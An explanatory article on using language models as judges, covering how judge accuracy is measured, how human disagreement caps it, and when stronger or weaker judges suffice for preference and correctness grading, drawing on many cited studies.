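# Stronger and weaker AI models as judges: who grades better, and when a weak judge is enough

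## How a model judge works and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and people now often use one to grade the output of another. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The generator is the model that writes the answer, and the judge is the model that returns a verdict or a score on it. A model that returns a correction, a rewritten answer or a list of faults is called a reviewer. Judges vary in size and price, so anyone who sets one up has to decide how capable it needs to be. That means knowing whether a stronger model grades better than a weaker one, by how much, and when a cheaper one is good enough. The answer depends a good deal on what the judge has to decide and what counts as a correct decision.

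### What a judge receives and returns

Most judges are ordinary language models with special instructions. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the input as the item to grade plus a context, usually a prompt template, and the output as a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. One of their templates reads:

> Is the sentence supported by the article? Answer "Yes" or "No".

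The article and the sentence come next, and the judge returns one word. The question is about a criterion, a single stated requirement that an answer meets or fails. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. Some graders send the judge one criterion per request, while others send the whole rubric at once and ask for a verdict on each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried both methods in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They treated the one-at-a-time method as primary because a judge that sees the whole rubric may let its opinion on one criterion affect the next, as human raters do.

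In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or, in some tests, calls a tie. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so careful experimenters ask twice, swapping the order. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) credits a judge only if it picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Under that rule, a judge that flipped a coin each time and never called a tie would pass on a quarter of the pairs rather than half.

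The remaining common format is a score for one answer. In a widely copied 2023 prompt, which *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reprints, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. The prompt does not define what a 7 means or how much accuracy should count relative to creativity. A judge's scores can also conflict with its pairwise choices. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes an answer that scores 5 but does not win a direct comparison with an answer that scores 4. Pairwise choices can even conflict with one another. A judge may prefer the first answer to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third.

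### Why people use judges, and where

Grading by human experts is slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts in the relevant occupations took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour.

Rao and Callison-Burch collected 5,003 single-criterion verdicts from each of several judges. At list prices or as billed, the full set cost about $1.80 from GPT-5.6 Luna, $4.20 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $20 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three models are from their vendors' fast, cheaper tiers. The quickest finished in about 14 minutes and the slowest in an hour and three quarters. Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities over the permitted answers and writes no text, produced the same number of verdicts in 29 seconds for six cents.

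Model judges are most familiar from benchmarks. They also supply rewards in training, where the generator is trained to raise the judge's score, and act as verifiers that pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any. Outsiders can use them to check a system already in service. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows for medical searches. GPT-4.1 graded them against 41,180 criteria from physicians' rubrics, probably too many for a panel of physicians to check. The median overview had 12 criteria, and GPT-4.1 graded each criterion in a separate request.

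### What people prefer and what is correct

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a reference label for each item, which is the verdict the judge should have returned. The label may come from people, from a program that checks answers, or from another model. What the label represents matters more than its source. It can record which answer people prefer or which answer is correct, and the literature often conflates the two.

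Tan and colleagues rank the criteria for judging an answer. It must first follow the instructions, then be factually and logically correct, and style should decide only between answers that do both. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question. They worry that human graders who are short of time reverse this order on hard questions and reward the answer that looks more plausible or is longer.

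So they built labels that don't depend on taste. They took questions with known answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and coding contests, and sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o. They kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs. Since both responses in a pair come from the same model, their style gives a judge little indication of which is correct.

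Preference has no such answer key. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to compare two home-workout plans. All 19 judges in that analysis found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable opinion on insight found the first more insightful. Yet the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which plan was better. They agreed on these qualities but weighed them differently, and no fact about workouts determines which weighting is correct.

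A judge can do well at matching correctness labels and poorly at matching human preferences. Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges on both. On a set of JudgeBench pairs, Kimi-K3 matched 93.5% of the correctness labels and Llama-4-Maverick matched 66.9%. On Arena-Expert, a set of human preference votes, each matched 59.0% of the votes.

### What "stronger" means

Papers use "stronger" to mean at least three things without keeping them distinct. A stronger model may be better at tasks in general, as measured by its average score over many benchmarks. It may be able to solve the particular item it is judging, or it may just be larger or more expensive to run.

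A model's general ability often doesn't match its ability on a particular question, since a model with a high average still fails some questions that a weaker one gets right. Tan and colleagues built their set from questions that GPT-4o answers unreliably, and they warn that it may therefore be unfairly hard for GPT-4o compared with other models of similar general ability.

A model's size is at best a rough guide to its accuracy as a judge. On the JudgeBench pairs of Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), reached 81.2%, while Mistral-Small-24B, six times as large, reached 61.7%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.3% and the 397-billion-parameter model 85.7%. That difference is four pairs out of 154, which is effectively a tie, even though the second model is nearly fifteen times as large. Price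 is a slightly better guide. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about eleven times as much as Luna and had higher raw accuracy on six of the nine test sets, the same on one, and lower on two.

The stronger of two models is best defined as the one that scores higher on a given task when each does it alone. An experimenter can then test separately whether that model can solve a specific item.

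### Measures of agreement for yes/no verdicts

The obvious measure is the share of items on which judge and label agree. It misleads whenever most answers are good. Four other quantities help, and all of them come from counting how the judge treats good and bad answers:

- True positive rate (TPR) = good answers accepted / all good answers
- True negative rate (TNR) = bad answers rejected / all bad answers
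- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2
- Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each accepted answers at random, at its own overall rate. Chance level is 50% for balanced accuracy and 0 for kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose 90 of 100 answers are good. Judge A accepts all 100. Judge B accepts 84 of the 90 good answers and rejects 6 of the 10 bad ones.

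| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labels | 90% | 90% |
| TPR | 100% | 93.3% |
| TNR | 0% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 76.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

Judge A accepts every answer, and 90% of the answers are labeled good, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. This equals the observed agreement, so Judge A's kappa is zero. Judge B accepts 88 answers (84 good and 4 bad), so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.804, and Judge B's kappa is (0.9 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49.

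Which number to report depends on the purpose. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider someone who uses a judge to compare generators. If a share x of a generator's answers is truly good, the judge will accept a share

TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

and a true difference between two generators comes out multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. For Judge B that factor is 0.53. Two generators that are really 10 points apart will look about 5 points apart. Judge A's factor is zero, and it would give every generator full marks. Balanced accuracy is J on a different scale, (J + 1) / 2, so both rank judges in the same order.

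Their practical example has 1,000 items, of which 83 break a safety policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other items. A second judge caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most items are harmless, but the first, which finds more violations, has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

Collot and colleagues also object to kappa because it changes with the mix of good and bad answers, even if the judge stays the same. If 99% of the answers are good and Judge B's TPR and TNR are unchanged, its kappa falls from 0.49 to 0.13. This makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare. The problem mostly disappears in pairwise tests, where the labels are already balanced and plain accuracy works well enough.

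Balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, and a high TPR can make up for a poor TNR. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical solutions, therefore also reports the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, which is low when either rate is low. Judge A scores 0 on that measure and Judge B scores 73%. TNR alone is more useful when the main concern is to let no bad answer through.

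The gap between raw agreement and the corrected measures also appears in real evaluations. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, mark nine models' answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect, using reference answers. The task was clear enough that human graders agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time. Almost every judge had high percent agreement with the human verdicts, but the judges differed more on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that computes chance agreement from the two graders' average acceptance rate. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59, compared with roughly 0.88 for the best judges. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave an answering model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one.

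Worse judges accepted roughly as many good answers as better judges did, but rejected far fewer bad ones. A single TNR also combines errors that a judge may catch at very different rates. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the top judges, rejected 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of answers that were merely incomplete. These models are long out of date, but percent agreement can still make a judge look better than it is, for the same arithmetical reason.

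### The ceiling set by human disagreement

When two competent people give the same answer opposite verdicts, no judge can match both. The more often people disagree, the more labels depend on which competent person gave them, and no judge can reliably predict those labels.

Researchers therefore compare how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. They often call the human figure a ceiling, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose each rater sides with the majority view 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always returned the majority view would agree with each of them on 80%. So a score slightly above the human figure is weak evidence that a model judges better than an expert. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, for example, o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.603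 with two experts, compared with 0.589 between the experts.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much comparing a model with a median rating can exaggerate its advantage over human raters. Six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes) explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where the ratings differed most, GPT-4's chance-corrected agreement with the median of the six was 0.63, while individual raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. But a median varies less than one person's ratings. Comparing each person with the median of the other five raised the human score to 0.57, and the remaining gap was within sampling noise.

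Some items also produce more disagreement than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with people much less on texts that people disagreed about, and that models also disagreed more with one another on those texts.

The ceiling on a judge's measured accuracy is how often people agree with each other, and it depends on the question. In *GDPval*, where experts ranked whole pieces of professional work, they agreed with one another 71% of the time and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark whose criteria are objective checks such as computed values and required fields, people agreed on 99.8% of verdicts and the judge matched them on 96.2%. The *MKA* judge has a much higher score but does worse relative to its ceiling, because it disagreed with people about nineteen times as often as they disagreed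 with each other. The *GDPval* grader disagreed with the experts only slightly more often than they disagreed with each other.

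## Do stronger judges agree more with human preference?

Stronger judges agree more with human preference, up to a point. The smallest judges do little better than chance, and agreement rises quickly as judges improve. On everyday chat it then levels off, and the largest judges score about the same as models a hundredth of their size. The judges may be missing something they could predict, or the human labels may leave nothing more to predict. Which explanation the evidence supports depends on the dataset.

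### From one figure to twenty datasets

The belief that a strong model can stand in for human graders comes largely from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). The paper reported that GPT-4, then the strongest model, agreed with human votes over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the figure came from a single kind of task, comparing chatbot answers.

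Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested models on a much wider range of tasks. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to the JudgeBench of Tan and colleagues), combines 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-annotated items, covering grammar, toxicity, translation, summaries, dialogue and reasoning. They gave the models the annotators' original instructions where these were available. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.84 on a set of instruction-following comparisons, 0.05 on one set of dialogue judgments and −0.24 on a set about conversation safety. Safety scores were low partly because models often refused to give a verdict, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one. Human disagreement explains only some of the variation, since individual annotators reached a kappa of 0.58 with the pooled human view on the dialogue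 set where GPT-4o scored 0.05.

Averaged over the yes/no and category tasks, GPT-4o and the open model Llama-3.1-70B both scored 0.28 for agreement with human judgments, and the smaller Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.21. The gap between GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B varied by task. On the instruction-following comparisons, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.54. On a companion set where the worse answers look misleadingly good, the scores were 0.58 and 0.06. Mixtral-8x7B scored higher than GPT-4o, 0.55 to 0.34, on judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

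All the models also matched the scores of non-expert annotators better than those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models pick up easily. If so, a model's high agreement with ordinary people's preferences could partly reflect a shared reliance on those features.

### Growth at the small end

Models from different companies differ in training as well as size, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each trained as a judge by the same procedure. One version of the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer, and the other only gave each answer a numerical score. In both versions, accuracy on human-labelled pairs rose consistently with size, as did agreement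 with the labels of four other benchmarks.

The researchers also planted misleading cues, for example by rewriting the worse answer to sound more confident or to cite an authority. Larger reasoning judges were misled less often, while the scoring judges resisted the cues about equally well at every size. The judges had been trained to ignore such cues, so these results may not apply to ordinary models. The results also don't cover the largest models, since the series stops at 14 billion parameters.

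Zhou and colleagues also tested models without extra training. On the original pairs, before they added any cues, Qwen2.5-7B matched 71.8% of the human labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 83.9%. That gap is hard to interpret because, for nine of the twelve subsets, they kept a pair only if another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human label after they added the cue. This removes many of the pairs on which people and strong models disagree, which inflates strong judges' scores.

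Three subsets were not filtered. In two of those, the human-preferred answer always came first, so a judge could score higher by favouring the first position. Qwen2.5-7B beat Claude on one of them, 85.6% to 79.6%, but lost 30% of its correct verdicts when the order was reversed. The third unfiltered subset looks the fairest. On it, the stronger judge still did better, with Claude scoring 74.0% and Qwen2.5-7B 63.2%. But the four best judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2) all scored between 71.6% and 74.0%.

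### Strong models that agree less

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison. Fifty-four models graded 1,994 answers to factual and document-based questions, and three trained human annotators also graded each answer. All the graders compared the answer with a supplied correct one and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The study therefore measures whether models apply a marking scheme as people do, which has little to do with taste.

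The human graders' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Within a family, larger judges came closer to that and then stopped gaining:

| Family | Size and kappa with the human graders |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560; 12B: 0.686; 27B: 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532; 32B: 0.753; 72B: 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730; 70B: 0.798; 405B: 0.790 |

Across families the order was much looser. GPT-4o scored 0.728 and GPT-5-chat 0.720, both slightly below Llama-3.1-8B and further below Qwen3-4B, at 0.749.

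Han and colleagues classed 23 judges as "human-like", meaning their scores correlated strongly with the average human score and their kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average. Among the open models with a stated size, these judges range from 12 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers describe the top ones as having 30 to 72 billion, but they rank these judges by closeness to the human average, not by highest agreement. Four other judges agreed with the graders more than the human-like range allows and were classed as "super-consistent". The limits of that range are uncertain because the standard deviation is based on only three pairs of human graders. Qwen2.5-32B is inside the range with a kappa of 0.753, while Qwen3-4B is outside it with 0.749.

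A capable judge can agree less with people because it is too strict. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches from debates, averaging about 600 words. Expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems had produced the rest. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. That question has no answer key, so this study is a better test of preference than *Judge's Verdict*.

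The researchers measured agreement in two ways. First, they took pairs of human raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater with a model, and computed a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Second, they compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Larger models generally did better on both measures, and those with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently badly. But Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B beat GPT-4o on kappa, and o3, a reasoning model that was among the most advanced of its time, underperformed even on the ranking measure.

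The two measures can give different results because kappa depends on the scores themselves, while the ranking measure depends only on their order. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but ranked the speeches less well. Stronger judges tended to give lower scores than people, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human debaters' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, nearly two points below the average score people gave them. Such a judge can put the speeches in the right order even when its scores differ from people's. The kappa comparisons are also noisier, since any two raters scored few of the same speeches.

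Strictness probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5-chat's result in Han and colleagues' study. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation, but GPT-5-chat's correlation with the average human score was 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the best judges. So GPT-5-chat also ranked the answers differently from the human raters, or it was stricter on some answers than on others.

### A plateau on chat preferences

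Cao and colleagues provide the best current test of a plateau. They ran their 21 judges on 17 datasets, some labelled for preference and some for correctness. One of the preference sets, HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, records which of two AI assistant replies a person preferred. The HH-RLHF accuracy figures come from 1,000 of these pairs. The table gives the Qwen3.5 family's accuracy on HH-RLHF, on votes from Arena (a public chatbot-comparison site), and on JudgeBench's correctness labels.

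| Qwen3.5 model | HH-RLHF | Arena votes | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 40.8% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| 2B | 55.8% | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| 4B | 57.9% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| 9B | 60.9% | 61.4% | 80.5% |
| 27B | 62.6% | 65.1% | 88.3% |
| 122B | 63.7% | 61.3% | 88.3% |
| 397B | 62.6% | 61.7% | 85.7% |

The smallest model falls below 50% partly because an unreadable verdict counts as an error. On HH-RLHF, most of the gain in accuracy is reached by 4 billion parameters, and accuracy barely changes beyond 27 billion. On the Arena votes, the 4-billion-parameter model does as well as the two largest.

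The top scores in this table may be close for two reasons other than a true plateau. The two largest models use only 10 and 17 billion of their parameters for each word, while the 27-billion model uses all of its parameters, so the largest models' advantage is smaller than their sizes suggest. Cao and colleagues also kept only pairs on which Qwen3.5-27B's judgments were stable, which may have favoured that model.

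Neither problem explains why unrelated models score about the same. All fifteen judges with 24 billion parameters or more scored between 60.5% and 64.2% on HH-RLHF. Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 64.2%, Gemma-4-31B scored 63.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7 trillion, scored 62.7%. With 1,000 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The same fifteen judges ranged from 59.7% to 93.5% on JudgeBench, so they differ widely in ability even though their HH-RLHF scores are close.

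### Are the judges or the labels at fault?

Suppose first that the labels are the problem. People disagree about which reply is better, and each HH-RLHF pair records only one choice. If that choice matches the majority view with probability q, and a judge matches the majority view with probability m, then (assuming the two kinds of miss are independent) the judge agrees with the label at a rate of

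m × q + (1 − m) × (1 − q)

If individual human labels match the majority view 65% of the time (q = 0.65), a judge that always picks the majority view scores 65%, one that picks it 90% of the time scores 62%, and one that picks it 80% of the time scores 59%. Noisy labels therefore cap the score and shrink the differences between judges, so a ten-point improvement in picking the majority view raises the score by only three points. Fifteen judges of very different quality could easily score within four points of each other.

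Some of the pairs look like matters of opinion. In one, a user asks how to become a morning person. The first reply suggests dropping the label and thinking of oneself as someone who gets up at 7:00, while the second recommends several alarms, an encouraging note or a dog. The recorded human choice is the second. The 21 judges split 10 to 11, and seven people whom Cao and colleagues asked split 2 to 5.

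Those seven people rated 21 such contested cases from various datasets. Any two of them agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on specific qualities, such as which answer was more detailed. The researchers chose these cases because models had disagreed about them, so the figures show that people also disagree on many of the pairs that divide models, but they don't measure how noisy HH-RLHF is as a whole.

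The other possibility is that the labels follow a consistent taste and the judges don't share it. Cao and colleagues tested this by leaving each judge's perceptions alone and changing only its priorities. They asked each judge which of two answers had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, empathy, detail and factual accuracy. They asked in both orders and counted an answer only if it stayed the same. A simple statistical model then predicted the label:

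probability that the label favours A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that quality in answer A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no stable answer. The weights w set how much each quality counts, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

If a judge detects the right things but weighs them wrongly, its accuracy should jump after the change. This happened on the human votes that Zheng and colleagues collected for MT-Bench. Before the change, judges' accuracy on those votes had no clear relation to their strength. Qwen3.5-397B got 51.3%, barely above chance, while Gemma-3-27B got 73.6%. Afterwards, every judge except the two smallest scored between 76.0% and 81.4%, and Qwen3.5-397B reached 80.2%. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so some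 may appear in both the training and test pairs and inflate the gain. Still, the labels were far more predictable than the judges' own verdicts suggested, so most of the failure came from the judges rather than the labels.

On HH-RLHF, the average gain was only 3.2 points. Qwen3.5-122B scored highest afterwards, at 67.9%, while Kimi-K3 rose by less than a point to 65.1%. So judges can score above 64%, but the new priorities moved the group only slightly past it.

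Noisy labels are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the HH-RLHF plateau. This isn't proven, because people may weigh qualities differently from one question to the next, which a single set of weights can't capture. Several independent votes on each pair would settle the question by showing how often people agree.

### Equal agreement, different tastes

An agreement rate shows how often a judge matches the labels, but not on which pairs. Two judges that each match 63% of the labels could miss the same pairs, or they could miss entirely different pairs and disagree with each other on 74% of the set.

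Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-31B scored almost the same on HH-RLHF (63.8% and 63.4%) but were 21 points apart on JudgeBench, so HH-RLHF scores alone would not show how much they differ as judges. Cao and colleagues also fitted weights to each judge's own verdicts across the whole collection. In those weights, Gemma-3-27B puts empathy above correctness, while Gemma-4-31B puts instruction-following above correctness.

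Zhou and colleagues found a similar pair among judges that only give scores. Two models built on Llama-3.1-8B matched 83.1% and 83.0% of the human labels. When the researchers added misleading cues, the first reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the second 11.4%.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied what such differences in taste consist of by comparing how people and models respond to references in answers to scientific questions. Researchers voted on the 12,249 comparisons in its main dataset. Four AI judges with 27 to 70 billion parameters chose between the same answers. A regression then estimated how each feature of an answer relates to its chance of winning, controlling for the answer's length and content, the model that wrote it and the type of question.

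Human voters mildly favoured answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, and the AI judges favoured them more strongly. An increase of one standard deviation in variety went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning with people and a 5.2- to 7.5-point higher chance with the judges. An equivalent increase in the total number of citations went with a chance of winning that was 3.5 points lower with people, 2.1 points lower with Llama-3.3-70B, and 12.8 points lower with Skywork-Critic-70B, a model the same size as Llama but trained specifically to judge. It had no clear effect with Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-30B. Gemma and Qwen also strongly favoured longer answers, while Skywork hardly did.

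These are correlations, and the human voters could open the cited sources while the judges saw only the text. A follow-up experiment on a smaller dataset altered the reference lists. Wrong publication years made all four judges less likely to choose an answer, but a plausible wrong year in the past had a larger effect than an impossible year in the future, even though the future year was more obviously false.

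Hou and colleagues conclude that choosing a judge by its accuracy against human preferences can hide such quirks. Their two 70-billion-parameter judges differ sharply in how they treat the number of citations, so a larger model won't necessarily have more human-like preferences, which depend heavily on training.

### Where extra strength still helps

For ordinary chat preferences, most of the benefit of a stronger judge comes from avoiding the weakest models. Size is as rough a guide to agreement with people as it is to correctness. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters agreed with 63.6% of the Arena votes, while Llama-4-Scout with 109 billion agreed with 57.9%.

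Stronger judges still agree more with people when preferences depend on something the judge has to work out. One dataset that Cao and colleagues used records which of two summaries people preferred, and a good summary has to get the original text right. Of the two Gemma models that tied on HH-RLHF, the older scored 58.5% on this dataset and the newer 70.5%, while Kimi-K3 scored 72.9%. Adjusting the two Gemmas' priorities to fit the human labels cut the gap between them from 12 points to 6. So about half of the newer model's advantage came from different priorities, which a few labels can correct, and the rest may come from reading the text better.

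Judges' perceptions differ most on factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed about which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but they agreed about which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Most competent judges share the perceptions behind a preference based on tone or detail, but they often differ when the preference depends on accuracy.

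When a small judge struggles with matters of taste, examples of the desired taste can improve it as much as switching to a far larger model would. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B matched 63.8% of the labels across all 17 datasets. Refitting its priorities with 256 labelled pairs from each dataset raised its agreement to 67.8%, one point above the unadjusted 9-billion-parameter model. Training the model itself on all 35,156 available pairs raised agreement to 72.9%, compared with 72.7% for Kimi-K3, which is about 700 times the size of Qwen3.5-4B and had no such training.

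## Does judging correctness require being able to solve the task?

Strong judges match people's preferences about equally well, but their agreement with correctness labels can differ by more than 30 points, most likely because some can solve the problems and others can't. It is less clear how much the ability to solve a problem should matter, because two reasonable ideas lead to opposite conclusions.

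One view is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. If grading is like that, a weak model can grade a strong one. The other view is that a judge can't check an answer unless it can work the answer out itself. To confirm a compound's boiling point, for example, a judge has to know it.

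### Better solvers are usually better judges

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the second idea. They expected that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time would struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o judge pairs of its own answers. It picked the right one in 50.9% of pairs when asked only for a preference, and in 56.6% when the prompt made it answer the question itself first.

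The paper's description of the lower figure as no better than guessing is too harsh, because coin flips would score only about 25% under JudgeBench's two-order rule. GPT-4o could tell the answers apart to some extent, but not reliably.

They then had four models solve the same questions without seeing any candidate answers. The table compares each model's accuracy as a solver and as a judge.

| Model | All: solving / judging | Mathematics: solving / judging | Coding: solving / judging |
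|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 63.3% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% |

Overall, each model's judging and solving abilities are close. But all four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, and the reverse was true for coding. This may be because a mistake in a derivation is often visible, while finding a bug by reading can require working out what the program does on unlisted inputs. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there are only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, and a guess is far more likely to succeed in judging than in solving.

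A second set of 270 pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives clearer evidence. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. The other four judges also did worse on the new pairs, but by only 1 to 7 points. Claude wrote both answers in each pair, so favouritism can't explain its drop. The pairs come from questions that Claude answers unreliably, and its judgments of those answers were also unreliable.

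Small models trained only to score answers look like an exception, but their results aren't directly comparable with those of ordinary models. Skywork's reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, picked the right answer in 62.3% of the original pairs, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and 56.9% for Llama-3.1-405B. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order can't affect it, and guessing would get 50% rather than the 25% expected for an ordinary model. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

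These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. Reasoning already helped a great deal then, raising o3-mini's score from 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.9% at its highest. The best current judges get most such pairs right, as Kimi-K3 did in the tests by Cao and colleagues, where it scored 93.5%.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same link between solving and judging in 11 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own answers against those of seven other models, and the researchers scored only the cases in which exactly one of the two answers was right. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on short programs.

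Those correlations probably overstate the link between solving and judging. One of the two answers is always the judge's own, so a judge that always picked its own answer would be right whenever that answer was correct. Better solvers would then look like better judges even if none of them could judge.

### How a judge's own mistakes reach its verdict

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having judges grade single answers from many generators. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and judges. The models answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language, all with known answers.

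Each of the 15 models attempted each problem 64 times, and their average success rate measured the problem's difficulty. Each judge then graded eight answers per problem from each generator, half right and half wrong where possible. The judge saw no reference solution and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

As problems got harder, the share of right answers that judges accepted (TPR) fell, while the share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR) showed no consistent trend. The judges' written reasoning suggests that TPR fell because judges tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer they are grading. When their own solution is wrong, they reject a right answer for not matching it.

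In one case, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob's bag holds six balls when he picks, and two of them are the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o, acting as judge, reasoned that Bob had to return the specific ball Alice had moved, arrived at 1/5, and marked the answer incorrect.

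To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-4o's reasoning for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. It found one in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on the hard set. These mistakes are therefore a major cause of false rejections, but they leave most of them unexplained.

Some of the rest may come from how a dataset defines a right answer. One reasoning question states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "Uncertain", presumably because nothing in the text rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B judged the answer to be "No", which counts as a false rejection, although many people would agree with it.

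A simple model shows what this kind of comparison can do to a judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge only solves the problem and checks whether the two final answers match. It finds the right answer with probability s. When judge and generator are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability c. Then:

- TPR = s
- TNR = 1 − (1 − s) × c

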